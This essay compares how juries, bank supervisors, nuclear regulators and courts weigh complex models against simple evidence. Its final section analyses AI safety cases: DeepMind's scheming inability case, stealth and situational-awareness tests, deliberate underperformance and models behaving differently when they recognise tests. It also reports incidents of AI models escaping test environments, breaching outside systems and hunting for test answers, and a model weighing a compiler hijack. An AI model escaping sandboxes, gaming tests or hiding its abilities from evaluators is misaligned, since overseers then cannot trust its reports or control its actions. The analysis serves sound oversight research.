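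The plaintiffs objected that jurors would wonder how glyphosate could be dangerous if regulators had allowed it for decades. A regulator's approval is simple evidence too, and jurors might trust it without examining the science behind it. Judge Chhabria planned to instruct jurors not to defer to agencies. He also expected jurors to learn that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, and to hear a warning that this classification was of limited use.

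The first of these trials, *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, began in February 2019. Insurance Journal's *Judge Grants Monsanto Request Limiting Evidence in Roundup Cancer Claims Trials* (2019) explained beforehand that jurors would hear about Monsanto's alleged misconduct in a second phase only if they first found that glyphosate had caused Hardeman's cancer. They found that it had, and Monsanto lost the second phase too.

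The verdict shows that a jury could blame Roundup for a cancer without hearing most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. That evidence may still have affected Johnson's jury. The two plaintiffs had different medical histories and different exposure to the weedkiller, so comparing one case from each type of trial can't isolate the effect of the format.

The verdict also does not prove that the jurors understood the epidemiology. Before trial, Chhabria ruled that a reasonable jury could find causation but barred parts of the plaintiffs' expert testimony as junk science. In *Pretrial Order No. 159*, Chhabria (2019) later refused Monsanto a new trial on the non-damages issues and found the experts' trial testimony, if anything, more reliable than before. One expert had overestimated how much Roundup Hardeman used, but Hardeman's actual exposure was far above the threshold in most of the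 population studies.

Both sides therefore had serious evidence on causation, whereas the Bendectin plaintiffs had little support from published epidemiology. That difference alone could explain why this jury found for the plaintiff on causation and the Bendectin jury found for the company.

### Experiments on divided trials

In a 1990 experiment, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens gave 66 six-person juries the same case and changed only how the trial presented it. The juries listened to a four-hour recording, with slides, of an invented lawsuit against a chemical company. The plaintiffs said the company's pollution had caused physical illnesses, from rashes to high blood pressure, and a lasting fear of cancer.

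Some juries heard the evidence on causation, liability and damages together, while others heard it in separate stages. Horowitz and Bordens also varied whether causation or liability came first, and whether a jury made one, two, three or four decisions. Some juries heard the whole case but decided only causation, so they can be compared with juries that decided causation after hearing only the causation evidence.

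Among juries that decided only causation, 87.5% found for the plaintiffs after hearing all the evidence, compared with 25% after hearing only the causation evidence. Across all versions of the trial, the corresponding figures for general causation (whether the pollution could cause such illnesses at all) were 85.4% and 68.6%.

The figures of 87.5% and 25% are consistent with seven of eight juries and two of eight, so each group probably had very few juries. If so, nine of the 16 juries found for the plaintiffs. If hearing the other evidence made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

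This is good evidence that material about one question can affect the answer to another. It is weaker evidence that company documents have this effect, because the juries that heard everything also heard about the plaintiffs' injuries. Horowitz and Bordens recorded the deliberations and found that juries used all the evidence on every issue. They seemed to use evidence about damages in particular to support their conclusions on causation. The influence was greatest on general causation, where the testimony was most ambiguous.

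In their story model of jury decisions, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie propose that jurors turn the evidence into a story, fill its gaps from their own experience, and choose the verdict that fits it best. A memo about a hidden risk can give the story a motive, and an injured child can give it an ending, but a relative risk of 1.3 provides neither. Jurors may therefore settle an uncertain question about causation in the way that makes the best story.

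An experiment by Landsman, Diamond and colleagues (1998), reported in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, comes closer to isolating the effect of misconduct evidence. Participants watched a video of an invented case modelled on asbestos lawsuits. Some heard the evidence on punitive damages from the start, and others heard it only after finding the company liable for compensation. All of them heard about the injuries before deciding liability, so a difference in their verdicts had to come from the punitive-damages evidence or from the extra decision itself. The researchers also varied the strength of the plaintiff's case between participants.

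| Question | In favour of the plaintiff after hearing everything | In favour of the plaintiff in a divided trial |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Bordens: causation as the only decision | 87.5% | 25% |
| Horowitz and Bordens: general causation, all versions | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| Landsman and colleagues: liability, weaker case | about 48% | 40.6% |
| Landsman and colleagues: liability, stronger case | about 62% | 45.1% |

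In the verdicts of individual participants, a weak case with the punitive-damages evidence did slightly better than a stronger case without it. When participants deliberated in groups, dividing the trial did not significantly change which side won, although juries that heard everything in a single trial failed to agree much more often. Discussion may therefore limit the effect of misconduct evidence on a jury's verdict, even when that evidence influences some jurors.

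Neither experiment establishes which format produced more accurate verdicts. Before the 1990 experiment, a panel of neutral professors had rated the evidence on liability as moderately favourable to the plaintiffs. Horowitz and Bordens thought the divided trials matched this rating better, but had too few juries to draw a firm conclusion. Jurors who hear only technical testimony may pay less attention or ask for too much proof, as the Bendectin plaintiffs feared.

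### The effect on damages

Companies usually ask for divided trials, but they can pay more when they lose one. In the 1990 experiment, the average award was $274,000 when juries heard everything together and $429,000 when they heard the case in stages. This may be because jurors who doubt that the company caused the harm might compromise in a single trial, agreeing to hold it liable in return for a smaller award. In a divided trial, those jurors may already have won the first vote, which ends the case before damages are set.

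Landsman and colleagues found a similar pattern for punitive damages. Among participants who had found the company liable, 75% awarded punitive damages after a single trial and 92% after a divided one. The average punitive award rose from about $1.1 million in single trials to $4 million in divided ones. A few very large awards inflated those averages, but the average in divided trials was still about twice as high when the researchers reduced the influence of those awards.

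Punitive damages are supposed to depend on how the company behaved, so jurors who award more after seeing its documents are not necessarily misusing them. Compensation should depend on the harm, since a broken leg costs the same to treat whether the company was careless or malicious. *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Shea Adams and Bourgeois, 2006) reports an experiment in which 59 mock juries of five to seven people decided a product case. When juries decided compensation before punishment, their compensatory awards varied less and were less often extremely high. Those jurors also reported using the evidence more appropriately, though people may not be good judges of what influenced them.

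## Bank, nuclear and environmental regulators

Unlike jurors, who hear one case and rarely learn whether they were right, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors deal with the same firms for years, employ technical staff, and can sometimes compare a model's predictions with what happened later. If courts make little use of models because judges lack expertise, we would expect these officials to rely on them more. Many do, but they usually keep a simpler rule alongside the model, for reasons that the history of bank models shows.

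### How a bank's model sets its capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who absorb the losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators set a minimum. The first international agreement, Basel I (1988), sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed requirement. From 2007, its successor, Basel II, let large banks use their own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany.

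The bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The regulators' formula converts that probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted loan. For an unsecured €1 million loan to a company, the simple approach fixes the weight at 100%, so the bank needs €80,000 of capital. If the model's estimate is 0.38%, the weight is about 65% and the bank needs about €52,000. If the estimate is 0.54%, it needs about €61,000.

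A bank therefore saves money by estimating low, and supervisors knew this. Before approving a model, they examined it themselves and required the bank to have used it internally for at least three years. The bank then had to test it against actual defaults every year. This took a lot of work, since many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them.

### What happened to the German loans

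Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, mostly the largest, applied to use models. Supervisors approved their loan portfolios one at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others whose capital didn't. The bank had to report a probability of default for both. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012:

| Loans at the 45 banks | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
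|---|---|---|---|
| Capital depends on the estimate | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Capital doesn't depend on it | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were slightly too cautious when they didn't affect capital requirements and too optimistic when a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. The two groups contained different borrowers, but the gap also appeared when the same company borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. The estimate that affected capital requirements was then 22–29% lower than the one that didn't.

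The errors were largest for the borrowers the banks rated safest. The formula is steepest for these borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

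The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. Like Meta's spending on Reels, interest rates are good evidence because a company that misjudges them loses money or customers.

Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. If three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, the most optimistic bank will probably offer the best terms and win the loan, so the official records will show 1%. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened and don't accuse the banks of fraud. Whatever the cause, the banks held less capital than the regulators had intended.

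### Why the supervisors missed it

The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who checked how well they ranked borrowers would have been reassured. But their estimates of default risk were too low overall.

Supervisors also looked at models one at a time. Suppose a portfolio contains 500 loans and the model predicts that 1.8% of them, or nine, will default. If the true rate is 2.6%, the supervisor will typically see 13 defaults. But even if the model is accurate, there is about a 12% chance of 13 or more defaults, so seeing 13 would hardly justify accusing the bank of bias. Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 yearly records of such loans, so chance could not explain the difference. They also had estimates of the interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

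German supervisors therefore gave the models too much weight, which is the opposite of the mistake that the asymmetry predicts, and they had more expertise than any jury. The result also separates the effect of complexity from that of self-interest. The same banks produced usable estimates for loans where the estimate did not affect their capital, so the difficulty of predicting defaults can't be the whole problem.

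### Simple rules for banks

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued for simpler regulation in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought that regulators trying to catch a financial crisis might also do better with a rule of thumb. According to the Bank of England's summary of the paper, Haldane wanted regulators to be more sceptical of banks' internal models and to put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-based requirements.

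The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, without adjusting for risk. The international minimum is 3%. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in assets, with an average risk weight of 30% under its own models. The requirement to hold 8% of risk-weighted assets comes to €2.4 billion, but the leverage ratio requires €3 billion. (This ignores slight differences in how the two rules count capital.) If the bank lowers its risk estimates until the average weight is 25%, it still needs €3 billion.

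Banks can exploit simple rules too. Under Basel I, a risky company loan needed as much capital as a safe one in the same category and earned more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the risky one. The leverage ratio has a more extreme version of this flaw, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan of the same size to a failing business. The Building Societies Association's *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, a response from a British lenders' group, supported the ratio as a cross-check on risk-based capital but opposed making it a parallel set of requirements.

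Regulators kept both. In 2017 they also agreed an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its capital requirement from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

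European Union rules set the floor at 55% for 2026, which wouldn't affect this bank, and raise it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom postponed the start of its own version to January 2027.

Supervisors could instead write the models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would learn which loans were riskier than the official model estimated and make more of them.

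### Multiplying failures in a nuclear plant

For a nuclear plant, the complex model is a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a serious accident will happen. Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to work out a rate from past cases, so they break an accident into steps with failure rates they can estimate. They start with something going wrong, then draw an event tree that branches each time a safety system works or fails. To get the frequency of one path through the tree, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch along the path.

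A hypothetical nuclear plant loses grid power once every 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, but each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the reactor, but it fails one time in 20.

| Step on the worst branch | Chance of this step | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 1 in 20 per year | Once in 20 years |
| Both generators fail | 1/50 × 1/50 = 1 in 2,500 | Once in 50,000 years |
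| Steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 20 | Once in a million years |

The engineers repeat this for every branch that ends in damage to the reactor core and add up the results.

The table's simple multiplication is correct only if the two generators fail independently. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel could stop both, and the chance of such a shared fault when the grid fails is 1 in 500, the chance of losing both generators rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0024, and core damage becomes six times as frequent.

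Engineers can also leave out a branch. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that they missed a fault that would damage the core once in 1,000 years. That adds 1 in 100,000 per year to the expected frequency, ten times the figure they calculated. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments applies to numbers this small.

The plant's operator builds the risk assessment, engineers from other companies usually review it, and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can examine it. The commission calls its approach "risk-informed". In the late 1990s it explicitly rejected "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would rest on the calculated risk alone. An operator who wants to change a plant's licence must usually show that the calculated risk would rise very little and that the plant would keep its safety margins and several independent layers of protection. A rule from the 1970s, for example,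 sets one such margin by capping the temperature of the metal around the fuel in an accident well below the metal's melting point.

A fixed margin protects against some accidents left out of the event tree, and such omissions are the weakness that an outsider is least able to find. The risk assessment can also reveal dangers that fixed rules would miss, such as the shared fault in the generators.

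### When a simple number becomes a target

In the United Kingdom, inspectors judge a plant's safety partly against nine numerical targets. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister by the head of a government taskforce, explains where one of them came from. British policy treats a one in a million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. The standard model of radiation assumes that each sievert of dose adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a fatal cancer, and that the risk stays proportional however small the dose. Dividing gives

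0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Scientists are unsure whether risk stays proportional to dose at very low doses. The figure of 0.02 looks like a plain safety limit and shows neither these comparisons nor this uncertainty.

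Defenders say the figure is only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a goal, and that this raises costs without meaningfully improving safety.

Precedents can have the same effect. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a boiling water reactor, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, although that position was standard for boiling water reactors. They cited a 30 cm limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One proposed alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

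Fingleton also reports that British nuclear companies widely use probabilistic assessments to estimate a safety measure's benefit but seldom calculate its cost. Most of their arguments that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable are qualitative. This is some of the evidence that comes closest to showing the asymmetry among technical experts, since engineers who could produce a number often rely on words. They may expect inspectors to prefer a qualitative argument, or find it easier to add a safety feature than to defend a calculation. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less demanding earthquake protection at one new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

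The government had asked the taskforce to find ways to build nuclear projects faster, and the report doesn't cite the individual submissions behind its case studies. The inspectors might describe the same disputes differently.

### Judges and environmental models

In American environmental law, the agency often builds the model and a company or campaign group challenges it in court. The Environmental Protection Agency might, for example, model how far smoke from a power station will travel. The judge reviews the agency's decision and doesn't choose between rival models. The usual test is whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which depends on whether the agency considered the important issues and gave a sensible explanation.

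In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The court said that judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when reviewing scientific predictions of this kind, as opposed to simple findings of fact.

That is the opposite of the usual worry about judges and complex evidence, but a judge can uphold a model they privately doubt because Congress gave the technical decision to the agency. Judges don't defer in this way to the government's economist in a merger trial.

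Recent rulings have left this deference mostly intact. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, but the ruling did not cover findings of fact. In *Seven County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court called for substantial deference to agencies' judgements in environmental reviews.

Agencies still lose when a judge can see a gap without redoing the calculations. In 1994, a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a general air-pollution model for an industrial chemical called MDI, because the agency hadn't shown that the model suited the way MDI behaves. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the agency had based a plan to reduce ozone on what controls would cost across 23 states. Other courts then put the plan on hold in about half of them. The Supreme Court suspended it in the rest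 by five votes to four, finding that the agency probably hadn't explained why the plan still made sense with fewer states.

Models must meet a much higher standard under British law on protected habitats. According to Fingleton, an assessment must rule out harm to a protected site beyond reasonable scientific doubt, and the decision-maker must give considerable weight to the views of Natural England, the government's nature adviser. Accurate error bars on a prediction may therefore count against the developer.

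One dispute concerned guillemots that nest 103 km from a planned offshore wind farm. Natural England used the longest trips of six tracked birds to estimate how far the guillemots might fly for food, including one trip of 338 km in a year when their prey had collapsed. It added one standard deviation to the mean, which gave 153 km. An extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The British Trust for Ornithology considered the range implausible, but the developer must still compensate for 719 breeding pairs, at an estimated cost of £173 million, or about £240,000 a pair.

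The example comes from a law firm that advises on such projects, so it is probably not typical. But it shows officials relying on a simple statistic that was weaker than it looked. The law gave them a reason to do so, since it treats overlooking harm to a site as worse than overestimating it.

### Assurance without analysis

Regulators of dangerous industries also receive safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough. An official can read a whole safety case and still be unable to tell whether the analysis behind it is sound.

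On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review that reported in 2009, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft already had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

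The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". It concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. According to the review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

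Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a hidden fault destroyed one aircraft every 30 years on average, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of going 30 years without losing one to it. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says there had also been earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

If the authors would have declared the aircraft safe whatever its condition, their conclusion had a likelihood ratio of 1, like that of an economist who always reports harm. The document's length may have made this harder to notice. The review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", which might have encouraged authors to look for dangers instead of reassurance. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists this as one of four recommendations, out of 84, that the government rejected.

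Fingleton found a related problem in nuclear power, where safety cases had become so long and technical that readers might miss what mattered. A project's safety case, environmental assessments and planning applications often run to tens of thousands of pages in total. At two minutes a page, an official would need about four months of full-time work to read 20,000 pages. Some regulators hire consultants to do much of the assessment, which weakens the regulators' own scrutiny and gives the consultants little reason to want shorter documents. Offshore oil and gas has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* puts its safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and says very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

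Fingleton recommended shorter safety cases that plant operators would use. The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, and World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reported in early 2026 that the government planned to finish the reforms by the end of 2027. Shorter safety cases will help officials find weak arguments, but they won't supply missing analysis. The Nimrod's long safety case omitted the hot pipe, and a ten-page version could have omitted it just as easily.

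### Setting the rule in advance

Regulators with technical staff don't consistently favour simple evidence. German bank supervisors trusted models too much, and American judges defer more readily on scientific predictions than on ordinary facts. British nuclear inspectors come closest to favouring simple evidence, but they seem to overrate targets or precedents, which are different from internal memos. No one has measured how such officials would weigh an operator's private email against its risk assessment.

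More often, regulators set a rule for how to use a model and a simple measure together before any firm applies. In a merger trial, the judge often has to work this out after two economists have disagreed, so a company can gain by commissioning a contrary model. Commissioning another model doesn't help a bank under the leverage ratio, because it won't change the bank's total assets.

The drawback of this protection is that the rule applies to honest models as well as those shaped to understate risk. If the bank with €60 billion of risk-weighted assets has estimated its risks correctly, the output floor makes it hold €1 billion more capital than those risks justify. The floor also gives the bank a reason to replace some of its safest loans with riskier ones, because the extra risk requires no extra capital until the bank's own estimate reaches the floor.

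## What an AI safety case asks a regulator to weigh

A safety case for an AI model has the same basic form as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

A safety case consists of one broad claim, split into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence such as a test result. An official can accept every test result and still reject the broad claim if a step between them is weak. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step.

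*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common arguments that the most advanced models are safe. A developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example in May 2025, in Phuong and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The top claim is that a given model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. Two narrower claims support it:

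- To cause severe harm, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings.
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The evidence for the second claim comes from tests. In one, called Max Tokens, a setting in the model's own configuration file limits how much it can write at a time, but the task requires a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

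Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case's argument step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

### From "3 out of 11" to the top claim

DeepMind has since run the tests on newer models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to reach its danger threshold. To get from "3 out of 11" to the top claim, an official has to accept six assumptions:

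1. The tests showed what the released model can do. DeepMind tested a similar earlier version and expected the final one to perform alike. It looked for deliberate underperformance and found none, but some transcripts suggested that the model knew its surroundings were artificial.
2. Solving 3 out of 11 counts as failing. Phuong and colleagues themselves described their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".
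3. The eleven tests cover situational awareness. Nine of them check whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Gemini 3 Pro improved notably on a challenge outside that group, which involves reading logs, and a score out of eleven hides this.
4. The deployed system is no more aware than the tested model. In use, a model may have detailed instructions, tools, and memory of earlier sessions, which could supply the facts it failed to find in the test.
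5. A model without situational awareness can't cause severe harm. DeepMind cited two works as evidence that experts agree on this. The reviewers found that one of them also discusses failures that require no such awareness, as when a model exploits flaws in the way its training is scored.
6. Everyone knows what the top claim covers. The safety case doesn't define severe harm, and "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

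Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the original case, lacked the specific behaviours measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the awareness that would matter in real use.

The reviewers reached the same verdict on stealth, finding only two of the five tests informative. The stealth argument also assumes that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers' main counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million through faulty code in 2012, although that is less than half of their $1 billion threshold for severe harm.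 DeepMind could answer that both were accidents and that its case is about scheming, but its top claim isn't limited to scheming, and a saboteur could introduce the same faults deliberately.

The safety argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so having two sets of tests makes it stronger, but less so if both sets can fail for the same reason. Suppose an official is 80% sure that each set shows what DeepMind thinks it shows. If the doubts are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one set does. But a model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so on both, just as one bad batch of fuel can stop both of a nuclear plant's generators. A 10% chance of that lowers the figure to 86%. If the official is also only 80% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, the chance that the whole argument is sound falls to about 69%. The other 31% is not the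 chance of a disaster, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both awareness and stealth, because a model with awareness but little stealth might still, for example, persuade employees to relax their oversight.

DeepMind had already published ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list (reasons the safety argument might fail), which is a reason to trust its account of the tests. DeepMind also calls this approach to misalignment exploratory and doesn't tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may have held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. An official would need to establish the safety case's role in the release before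 assessing the tests.

### What a clean test result shows

Many evaluations produce a count, such as no forbidden actions in 300 trials. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and an official needs to know how far above. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

This equals 5% when *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

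| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The last row is far beyond any practical test, but Barrett and colleagues put the usual standard for systems that could cause severe harm at around one in a billion. They argue that testing a system from the outside is not enough to show that it meets this standard.

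The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an official should be 95% sure the rate is below 1%. If a company tested twenty models that each had a 1% failure rate, it should expect about one to pass all 300 trials.

Failures in testing raise the upper bound on a model's failure rate. Three forbidden actions in 1,000 trials, for example, give an observed rate of 0.3% and an upper bound of about 0.8%. Even a low rate can mean many failures in use. A model that handles a million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day.

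The bound also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how to certify a model's maximum failure rate with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general and more cautious formula. Under it, 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 7%, and showing that it is below 1% requires about 15,000. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

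### When more trials don't help

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario. The official then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Gemini 3 Pro had 50 attempts at the eleven awareness challenges. Another 50 would show more precisely how often it solves those challenges, but little about how it would do on a different one.

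Testers also have to bring out the model's full abilities, which they call elicitation. In DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, a model solves a challenge if it succeeds at least once. DeepMind allowed 10 to 30 attempts for its Gemini 2.0 models and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 75, so a test with few attempts can miss an ability the model has.

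Skilled elicitation can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an invented example in which a testing method provokes harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is acceptably safe. If the method fails, that result has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. A tester would need about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to get equally strong evidence on whether the failure rate is 0.1% or half that. But if the method also worked on 90% of safe models, its failure would not be evidence either way. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the method succeeds on safe models as well as on dangerous ones.

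A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. When a model correctly recognised a scenario as a test, it usually behaved more safely but sometimes behaved worse.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well throughout. A dangerous model then has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean result, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can't exceed 10, however many trials the developer runs. The same limit applied to the economist who might have reported harm whatever the data showed.

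The problem seems to be growing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for Google's October 2026 model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the model's awareness of tests "much higher" and found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses test awareness and deliberate underperformance under their own heading, so an official could at least find the discussion easily.

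Even a well-run test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 ordinary tasks. If 1% of real use involves a kind of task the tests left out, and the model fails on 5% of those tasks, they alone add 1 failure in 2,000 uses. The error bar doesn't include these failures, because it measures only the effect of chance on the trials the testers ran. An official with a day for the review would usually learn more by asking how the testers chose the scenarios than by checking the arithmetic.

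### The simple documents in the same file

An official may also have incident reports, transcripts of misbehaviour, internal messages and the developer's written thresholds. Anyone can read these, but each has its own problems.

Incident reports describe actual events, often outside the conditions that a safety case assumes. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. An OpenAI model had also escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for the test's answers.

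One incident report can refute a claim that a model can't do something. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that it can't, because it depends on how well the company monitors its models. The ynet article *Google Unveils a New AI Model but Isn't Rushing to Release It* relayed a report that an early version of Claude broke into outside systems during testing in January 2026. Anthropic found out only in August, after an earlier review had missed it, so the company could honestly have left the incident out of a safety case written that spring.

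Transcripts record what a model wrote and did, sometimes including its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes one in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, which turns source code into a working program. Argon wrote that if it did, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and that it must not. The line is appealing evidence in the same way as a hot document, such as an executive's email about raising prices. But it could mean that the model suspected a test, or that it was repeating a familiar phrase from its training data. A reader also needs to know how many transcripts the line was chosen from. If a model misbehaves in 2–3% of scenarios, a test of 1,000 scenarios will produce about 20 to 30 bad transcripts to choose from.

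Kaur's calculations show how much a single failure should count against a model. Suppose an official gives a model 520 harmful prompts and starts at even odds between an acceptable failure rate and one twice as high:

| Failure rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.005% and 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

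In the first row, one bad transcript is reassuring, because a model with a 1% failure rate would have produced about five. In the last row, a clean result hardly changes the odds, while a single failure raises the probability of the higher rate to two in three. The most serious harms are probably also the rarest, so an official worried about them has good reason to give one bad transcript more weight than hundreds of clean trials. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can behave that way, however many clean trials there are.

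Internal messages might show that safety staff objected to a release, or that managers chose a launch date before the tests were finished. Developers have little reason to put such messages in a safety case, but officials may still get them. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that EU regulators can request documents and interview employees. The EU's AI Office also has an online tool that lets developers' staff report problems anonymously. A message that reaches officials this way may be important, but an employee with a grievance, like a lawyer, can pick the worst line from thousands.

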